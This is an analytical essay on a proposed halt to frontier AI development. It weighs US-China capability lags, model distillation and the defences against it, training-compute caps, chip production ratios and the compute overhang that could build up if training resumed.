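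The plan asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, a tension that the columnist in The New Indian Express says the first essay does not resolve. The two aims are compatible in principle, since anything that slows China gives American developers more time. They are much harder to combine in diplomacy, because the third step needs China's consent and the plan would cut China's chip supply. Beijing rejected the plan within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Chip controls seem unlikely to change its mind, because in the Leuven model the follower stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and a smaller supply of chips does not increase that fear.

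### One forecast, opposite judgements

Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, agrees that it "need not compromise Western AI hegemony because China is too far behind". ChinaTalk, drawing on work by Avi Parrack and others on how the United States might pace AI development, expects a slowdown to use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it.

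Like Amodei, Chinese critics expect the United States to stay ahead. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei thinks this lead would allow the country to be cautious, while the newspaper thinks it makes the plan unjust. The smaller American and European companies object similarly to the part of Amodei's promise about commercial advantage, because if all the leading companies slow down together, each can expect to keep its place.

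The forecast is awkward to use in negotiations because predicting that the American lead would survive a slowdown gives American senators a reason to vote for one and Chinese officials a reason to refuse. To win over China, American negotiators would have to offer something that reduced the lead, such as chips or a generous training cap, or persuade Beijing that the danger justified accepting second place.

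Johnson's prediction differs from Amodei's mainly because Johnson is considering a halt by the United States alone. If inspections were poor, a halt that began in both countries might become a halt by the United States alone.

A halt could cost the leaders more than anyone else and still lock in their advantage. If it cost Anthropic half a trillion dollars in value and Mistral a few billion, Anthropic would have lost far more, but Mistral might still have no lawful way to catch up.

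## How soon others could match the models that already exist

How soon a company like Mistral or DeepSeek could match an existing model depends on how far behind it is, how much it can copy, and how large a model the halt lets it train. Nearly all published measurements compare American developers with Chinese ones, so in this section "leaders" means American developers and "followers" means Chinese ones. The calculations about training caps are an exception and apply to any company that is behind.

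### How far behind the followers are

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure a lag in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. But under a halt, the forward-looking gap measures how long a follower would take to catch up, because the leader's level stops rising. If the follower keeps improving as fast as the leader did, the two gaps are equal, and a follower seven months behind would reach today's frontier in seven months.

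Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, according to ChinaTalk's account of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

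Other estimates are close to Epoch's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, measured across dozens of tests. In June 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, which is broadly consistent with a seven-month lead, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

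Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, look closer still on one measure. A Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked those released between May 2024 and December 2026. For each model, he measures the time since a closed model first scored as well on a fixed version of a popular index. Most lags at release fall between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A halt that began just after a follower's release would therefore start from a smaller gap than one that began just before.

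Gaps in test scores are harder to use because their size depends heavily on which tests go into the index. According to War on the Rocks, the Stanford AI Index for 2026 found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better answer, down from 17 per cent in 2023. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 per cent below Claude Fable 5.2. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, which recently added tests that Chinese models do worse on, Kimi scores 47 against 65, or 28 per cent lower.

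The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, suggests it could reach nine months as American developers make their models harder to copy and the United States closes loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. That is a projection, and an Epoch comparison cited in the same article still put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

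Claude Mythos offers a rare chance to test a forecast of how soon others can catch up. Anthropic announced the model in April. In June, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said that China would have a model equal to it before the end of the year. That would be a lag of about eight months from the announcement, and longer from the day Anthropic finished the model.

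### What followers gain by being close behind

American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated from the past relation between compute and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk, which reports both figures, says the evidence for the distillation estimate is useful but scarce, and comes from sources such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar view, that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates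 that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which is longer than IFP's calculation implies. If that is right, Chinese developers gain more from following the leaders than IFP thinks, or use their chips better.

American developers at the frontier have no better model to distil, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times reports that this now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. A distiller gets the successful answers without repeating the search that found them. In one published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

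In distillation, the leader's chips also do much of the computation, since they generate the answers the follower trains on. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger countermeasures, adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill, others can distil it freely from that developer's model.

Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies broke its terms of service by using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Both counts come from Anthropic, the company making the accusations.

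Followers can also buy training material for less. ChinaTalk points out that leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks for reinforcement learning), which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. Ideas also spread when people gossip, change jobs or deliberately reconstruct others' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible helps too, because rivals can invest in it with less fear that it will fail.

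How much of China's progress depends on this is disputed. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the independent Chinese developers distil because they lack data, and that the big technology companies need it much less. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, though he acknowledged it was falling behind as a result.

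tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the like. They want to know how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. In a halt, the American-derived part would stop growing, since there would be nothing newer to copy, but followers could still absorb what already existed.

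Zhang thinks distillation can at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and will hardly ever let a company overtake them. This objection also matters much less in a halt, when nobody would be allowed to overtake. Distillation would still have limits, however. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A follower also cannot distil a model that its owner has never offered to the public.

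### The new defences

Leaders have begun to make distillation harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. They mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, which distillers value most. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent abusers. It also charges for the queries it blocks. The company says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Hindustan Times puts the cost to Anthropic at perhaps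 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

OpenAI reports a similar result. Its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Both companies measured their own defences, and they counted what distillers took rather than what rivals' models learned from it. Even after large cuts, distillers could still get enough to matter. A 90 per cent cut to the 180 million messages would leave 18 million, slightly more than the 16 million in the campaigns that Toner describes. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in the DeepSeek experiment, although the DeepSeek examples included reasoning.

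Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. In programming, much of the useful material remains visible, because a developer who uses Claude can see which files it edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese developers have gained most from following American models and where they are closest to the United States.

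A halt would give followers more time to distill the leader's best model, which means training their own models on its outputs. Without a halt, a follower that slowly collects outputs over two years ends up imitating a model that is two years out of date. If the leader's best model stayed the same for ten years, spending two years collecting its outputs would be worth the effort.

### A cap at today's frontier

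Suppose the leader's best model took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. This figure is assumed because developers publish too little about many models to estimate their training compute confidently. If the halt caps training compute at that level, a follower may legally train a model using the same amount.

How long followers would take to match existing models depends mostly on the terms of the halt. If they could keep learning from the models already on sale, the measured lag of about seven months is a reasonable guess. If the new defences shut them out completely from the first day, they would need longer, but probably no more than the 13 months that IFP derives from compute alone. If the halt let the leaders keep using their unreleased models, ChinaTalk's two months for those models would be added. These estimates assume that the followers' supply of chips keeps growing as before, which an agreement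 limiting chip production might prevent.

They would also need enough chips for the run itself. An H100 working at full speed would need about 16,000 years to perform 5×10²⁶ operations, so 32,000 of them would need six months, and longer in practice, because training never keeps chips fully busy. Large Chinese or American followers might manage that. In India, an equal share of the government programme's chip time would give each project only about 1/300 of what it needed. A generous cap lets followers with money and chips catch up, but doesn't help the rest.

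A fixed cap on training compute at today's frontier would soon stop halting progress, because training methods would keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year, an estimate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would after one year produce a model that had previously taken 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. To keep capability constant, the agreement would have to lower the cap just as fast, to about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 5.6×10²⁵ after two. Followers could then reach today's frontier at any time, and nobody could lawfully pass it.

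That arrangement would be the fairest to followers, but it would be hard to run safely. The technical body would have to know how quickly methods were improving, and an error would let someone train a model stronger than any that exists.

### A cap far below it

With the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, the leader keeps a model 500 times larger than anything a newcomer may train. A newcomer can match it only by using better methods. If the cap is C and methods improve by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years is worth C × gᵗ of today's operations. The follower catches up when this equals F, the compute that went into the leader's model, so

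t = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

If F is 5×10²⁶, C is 10²⁴ and g is 3, the wait is 6.21 divided by 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The following table gives the wait in years for other caps and rates of progress.

| Training cap | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

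Only the first rate, from Ho's study, is based on measurement. The others are assumptions, included to show how much the answer depends on speed. At a g of 6, each year brings as much progress as about 1.6 years at Ho's pace. At a g of 16 the figure is about 2.5 years, and at a g of 60 about 3.7. Progress might become this fast if AI took over much of AI research. The evidence for such a speedup was mixed in the summer of 2026. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a higher trend, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

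The zeros in the last row mean that a follower would not have to wait for better methods, but it would still need months to build the model.

The formula leaves out several things that would lengthen the wait. It assumes that leader and follower start with equally good methods, but a follower whose methods were a year behind would have to make up that year as well. It also assumes that progress continues at its old pace when nobody can run large experiments. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho's argument that developers with little compute have no particular reason to find new methods faster than those with plenty, and a low cap would leave every researcher with little compute.

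A sudden discovery would shorten the wait. Ho and his co-authors estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would cut the wait at the MIRI cap from 5.7 years to 3.9.

Distillation would shorten the wait only modestly. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead and distillation closes half of it, then distillation is equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute, because four is the square root of sixteen. Replacing C with 4C shortens the wait from 5.7 years to 4.4. This estimate is rough because it applies figures from an ongoing race to a halt in development, but a distiller would have to be far more successful than Chinese companies have been so far to make up a 500-fold difference.

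The MIRI draft would also ban the research that makes g greater than 1. If the ban worked perfectly, methods would stop improving (g = 1) and the follower would never catch up. If the ban were imperfect and methods improved by 30 per cent a year, matching the leader's model would still take about 24 years. Scher and colleagues also expect the technical body to lower the cap if methods do improve, in which case the follower would face a lower cap each time it got closer.

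The draft would let companies keep running old models of any size, which softens this considerably. A company like Mistral could replace its own model with the best open-weight one on the first day of the halt. If the halt had begun in early December 2026, that would have put the company about three months behind the leaders by Raschka's measure, and six or seven months behind by Epoch's comparison of GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5. With its own training capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, it could not train a better model from scratch for years, so the last open-weight release before the halt would determine how capable a model nearly everyone outside the leading companies could use.

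Followers could improve such a model a little within the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token (a word or part of a word). For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, 10²³ FLOP would cover about 170 billion tokens, or 33 million answers of 5,000 tokens each. That is enough to distil much of a stronger model's skill in programming or mathematics, if the inspectors approved the run and the stronger model's owner failed to stop the follower from collecting the answers. Because the limit is one five-thousandth of the compute assumed for the leader's model, a follower could close the gap in chosen skills much sooner than it could overall.

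### Copies that need no training

A cap on training does not restrict copying a finished model. Followers could catch up most simply if a leader published its weights. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, which has made them popular around the world, but 80,000 Hours notes that it is hard to make money this way, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A halt would make publishing less attractive, because a developer would be giving away the last strong model it could lawfully make. Today, a developer that gives away its best model can expect to have a better one within months.

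Governments might also object to open-weight releases. The American body that tests AI models assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune. Washington already reviews the strongest models before release, and ChinaTalk asks whether Beijing will license or lock down a Chinese model that matches Mythos. Open-weight models published before such restrictions would stay available for good, so followers that expected a halt would have reason to want the strongest possible open-weight release before it began.

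An owner could instead license its model, either by selling access or by letting a rival run a copy in the rival's data centres. This would immediately give the rival's customers the same quality, but it would also leave the rival dependent on the owner, as Mensch warns. A treaty could require leaders to license on fair terms to attract members. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, though they do not mention licences for particular models. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot passed some of its own users' questions to Claude, a rival has already used a leader's model to serve its customers without permission.

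A competitor that stole the leader's weights would immediately have an identical model. CNAS says that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights through cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes. But IFP recommends that government agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility, which suggests that the companies have no common standard that is strict enough. A halt would make theft more rewarding, because stolen weights, which now go out of date within months, would stay at the frontier until training resumed.

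The thief would still need chips to run the model, and under the MIRI draft any large cluster would be open to inspection. But the inspectors' first task would be to tell whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and running a stolen model would count as the latter.

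## What installed chips are worth during a halt and when it ends

A rival that had the leader's weights might be unable to run as many copies of the model, because each running copy occupies chips. Two countries with equally good models can get very different amounts of work out of them if one has far more chips. In this section, "leader" means the United States and "follower" means China, unless a passage compares companies.

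In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who studies AI hardware, compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but each unit costs more, it reaches fewer customers, and it has little capacity left to try new products. Similarly, a country with few chips can train a competitive model but then struggle to serve everyone who wants to use it. Another version of Heim's essay, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), puts the United States' share of total AI compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent.

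Engineers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If the United States has nine times as much, it has about 25 million. Suppose one copy of a strong model needs eight H100s, which is an invented figure. China could then run 350,000 copies of the model at once, and the United States more than three million. During a halt, neither country could make up for a shortage of copies by training a better model.

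### Parrack's argument for pacing

The nine-to-one ratio is central to Avi Parrack's argument in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Forethought, 2026). Parrack assumes that pacing is justified on safety grounds and asks whether it would put American security at risk. He concludes that it would not, because the United States' lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

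Compute speeds up research because a lab with more chips can run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. These figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87), which would mean a lab needs four times the chips to do research twice as fast.

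An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with about 29 per cent of its compute and use the rest to make its models safer and its weights harder to steal. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, which by the square-root rule would make it 1.4 times as fast, and still have more than 40 per cent of its own compute left for safety and security.

Parrack also argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy "something like 9x as many AI workers" in the economy and the armed forces. He thinks that is enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields and to outnumber China's AI everywhere else. He considers nine a minimum because if China put half its compute into research, American labs could match that with a small part of theirs, and the United States would have about 17 times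 as much compute left for deployment as China.

The figure of 17 follows if China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 on research. China then has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. This assumes only one American research effort the size of China's. If four American labs each matched it separately, they would use 2 units in total, leaving 7, and the ratio would be 14.

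Parrack is writing about a slowdown in which research continues, and a halt changes the sum. China could no longer spend half its compute on research, so it would presumably use that half to run models. Its AI workforce would double, while the American one would grow by about 6 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 17 back to 9. The American advantage in research speed would have no lawful use until the halt ended. The ninefold advantage in running models would remain, and Parrack's claim about AI workers depends on several assumptions:

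- Both countries need the same compute for the same task. If Chinese developers have smaller models that do a job well enough, they can run more copies on each chip.
- Peak speed is a fair measure of a chip's usefulness. When a chip runs a finished model, the speed of its memory often matters more.
- American chips work for America. Many of them serve foreign customers, and their owners are companies with plans of their own.
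- The United States has enough electricity to run them all.
- The nine-millionth AI worker is as useful as the first.

The last of these is the most doubtful. A software company can perhaps use ten thousand copies of a model as easily as one thousand, but a factory needs only enough to supervise its machines and processes. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a "physical loop" in which companies use AI across China's manufacturing base and collect data that improve the next models. Open-weight models reduce the compute that such uses need, and American chip controls do little to prevent these uses. During a halt the data could not go into more capable models, but Chinese manufacturers could still gain a great deal from models that need few chips. Counting AI workers by chips therefore overstates the American advantage in manufacturing,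 though it is probably a better guide to software and cyber defence.

### Why one source says nine and another sixteen

IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 compares the top American labs with the Chinese ones, while Parrack's 9 to 1 compares whole countries. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so the two ratios can both be right. Leaving aside the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, the ratios are consistent if the top American labs use a share of their country's compute about 1.8 times as large as the share Chinese labs use of theirs. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the countries, but this is probably IFP's figure for the top labs.

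Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between single labs is harder to reconcile with IFP's. If four or five American labs together have 16 times the compute of all the Chinese labs, each has three to four times the Chinese total. A ratio of 3.5 would then require a Chinese rival with nearly all of its industry's compute, as it might have if Beijing pooled it. The advantage over an ordinary Chinese lab is much larger. Epoch AI found that Anthropic has spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Parrack's figure is cautious for his purposes, since a ratio of ten would make American research about 3.2 times as fast as Chinese research under the square-root rule.

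The national ratio is uncertain mainly because nobody outside China knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch AI estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. With nothing else changed, a ratio of 9 to 1 would become 11 to 1 at the low end of that range and 6 to 1 at the high end.

Most published estimates for the two countries fall between those limits. Heim's shares give a ratio of about 6. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs records and production data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* also gives 7, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts the ratio at about 11 if the United States tightens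 its controls.

During a halt, the ratio of installed chips between countries would matter more than the ratio between labs, because any chip in a country could run a permitted model. The ratio between labs would matter again when training resumed.

### How many chips China can make

The national ratio would stay the same only if both countries added chips at the same rate. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so China's growth depends heavily on what Huawei can produce.

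Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent on the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

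High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year contain Chinese HBM, while half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

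More memory would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. By then its weak processors would also be holding it back, because American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. In an optimistic case for Huawei, it makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much, even if its output had stopped growing in 2028.

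SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast because the dies only do the calculating and need memory to be useful. SemiAnalysis' estimate suggests that Chinese output could rise quickly once the memory shortage eased.

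Anthropic's *2028* puts Huawei's compute at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' plans. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese developers, lobbies for tighter chip controls, and writes that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". But its 2026 figure is close to Epoch's, so the case for a large gap does not depend on Anthropic alone.

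Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia leave out other Chinese and American chipmakers. China also has Cambricon, Alibaba and others, which compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. In the US, Google has its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

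A halt would suit Huawei's chips better than the present race does, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one and depends more on memory speed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei's output, measured by memory bandwidth, to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar if it sells for $20,000, as Epoch assumes. In practice, Nvidia's better software would make Huawei's chip somewhat less competitive than that comparison suggests.

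### If the halt also covers chips

Suppose a halt stopped training but left both countries free to add chips. Suppose also that China's stock doubled every year while America's grew by half. Starting from 9 to 1, the ratio would shrink by a quarter each year, because 1.5 divided by 2 is 0.75. After one year it would be 6.75 to 1, after three years 3.8 to 1, and after five years 2.1 to 1. The two countries reach parity when 9 × 0.75ᵗ = 1, so

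t = ln 9 / ln(2 / 1.5) ≈ 7.6 years

Other rates of growth give very different answers.

| Yearly growth of China's stock | Yearly growth of America's stock | Years until parity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Grows by half | 7.6 |
| Doubles | Grows by a fifth | 4.3 |
| Doubles | None | 3.2 |
| Grows by half | Grows by a fifth | 9.8 |
| Grows by 30 per cent | Grows by half | Never; the gap widens |
| None | None | Never; the ratio stays at 9 to 1 |

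The evidence on production fits the row in which the gap widens. Huawei's output for 2026 would add about 31 per cent to a Chinese stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Doubling that stock every year for four years would bring it to about 45 million, but Epoch forecasts that Huawei would make only about a million in 2028 using Chinese memory. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and most of it goes to the United States. A halt would remove one reason for American companies to build data centres, but Epoch says that demand for chips still exceeds supply, so they would probably keep building to serve users. Parity in under eight years would require a sharp slowdown in American building and a much faster Chinese expansion.

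Imports could change the ratio faster than Chinese production. If the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, with better memory. Three million H200s would roughly double China's stock and cut a ratio of 9 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1. If the United States offered chips in return for Beijing's consent to a halt, it would therefore lose much of the advantage that Parrack counts on.

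Keeping the present controls would have the opposite effect, and inspections would tighten them. Smuggling chips into the declared facilities that the MIRI draft requires would be much harder. Inspections would also reveal the chips already in China illegally, and the two governments would have to agree on whether China could keep them. If China had to give up a third of its compute, a 9 to 1 American advantage would become 13.5 to 1. The tighter American rules on renting chips abroad have already left Asian data centres with spare capacity, and Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

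A freeze on production would roughly preserve the initial ratio. Both stocks would slowly shrink as chips failed, and the ratio would change if one side's chips failed faster. If America lost 10 per cent of its chips a year and China 15 per cent, to use invented rates, 9 to 1 would become about 13 to 1 after seven years. Replacing worn-out chips one for one would avoid this, and the council in the MIRI draft could set its yearly limit on output to allow for this.

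A freeze would be even harsher for third countries. According to Epoch, all countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022. They could get more only if members shared access to their existing chips.

A freeze on chip production with export controls still in place would do more than any other version of a halt to lock in the American advantage over China. It is also the version Beijing has least reason to accept. Under the "hardwired pause" proposed in Mint, by contrast, old training chips would end up worth little, and the advantage would pass to whoever made the replacements.

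### The overhang

While rules restrict training and chips keep improving, unused capacity for larger training runs builds up. This is called a compute overhang, and it could let developers suddenly train much larger models when a halt ends than they had before it.

An earlier overhang helped start the current AI boom, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of digital text were also available for training. Since the beginning of 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold. By 2026, demand had used up the spare capacity, and AI companies were short of chips.

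A halt that allowed chip production could create a new overhang. If America's chip stock grew by half each year, it would be 7.6 times as large after five years. If researchers also kept making training methods three times as efficient each year, each operation would achieve 243 times as much, and the largest possible training run would achieve about 1,800 times as much as before. With an effective ban on that research, the factor would be only 7.6, and if chip production were frozen too, there would be almost no overhang. The MIRI draft limits both chips and research, which would reduce the jump.

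During a halt, the owners of these chips would use them to serve customers, and a developer that wanted them for training would have to outbid those customers or cut them off. The overhang would therefore favour companies that could afford to lose revenue for a few months, and governments that could order data centres to switch to training.

### Old chips and new ones

The chips a country owned on the first day of a halt would matter less the longer it kept building. In the five-year example, they would make up 13 per cent of the American stock at the end, even if none had failed. If the stock grew at its recent rate, they would make up about 1 per cent. A leader that stopped building could not rely on its old chips for long.

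Measuring chips by peak speed understates how fast old ones lose value. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Memory and the links between chips had also improved, so an average unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the one before it. Where electricity is scarce, data centre owners have good reason to replace working chips with better ones.

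China has less need to do so. Freedom Frequency reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 25 million H100-equivalents would need about 53 gigawatts, less than 3 per cent of what China has added. Much of the new capacity is probably solar and wind, which do not run all day, but a shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop China from restarting quickly.

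### Who could restart fastest

Chips in one place, or closely linked, are much more useful for training than the same number scattered across a country. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents. At full speed, Horinger would need 71 days for the 5×10²⁶ FLOP run assumed earlier for the leader's best model, and Colossus 2 would need five. For a run ten times as large, Horinger would need almost two years and Colossus 2 about seven weeks. Real runs take longer, but the ratio would be similar, and probably worse for Horinger because Huawei's software is weaker.

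If the halt ended today, an American company would almost certainly be first to train a more capable model, though it might not be one of today's leading labs. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use, and their contracts might run out during a long halt. Google and Meta train their own models and could keep their chips for themselves.

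The side with more chips could also test more research ideas as soon as the halt ended. Parrack argues that a compute advantage becomes a research advantage, and this advantage could grow if AI systems did more of the research, which is why IFP calls compute "America's asymmetric advantage". The terms for lifting the halt could limit this advantage, for example by raising the training cap in steps, though a country with plenty of chips would reach each new cap sooner.

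### A short halt and a long one

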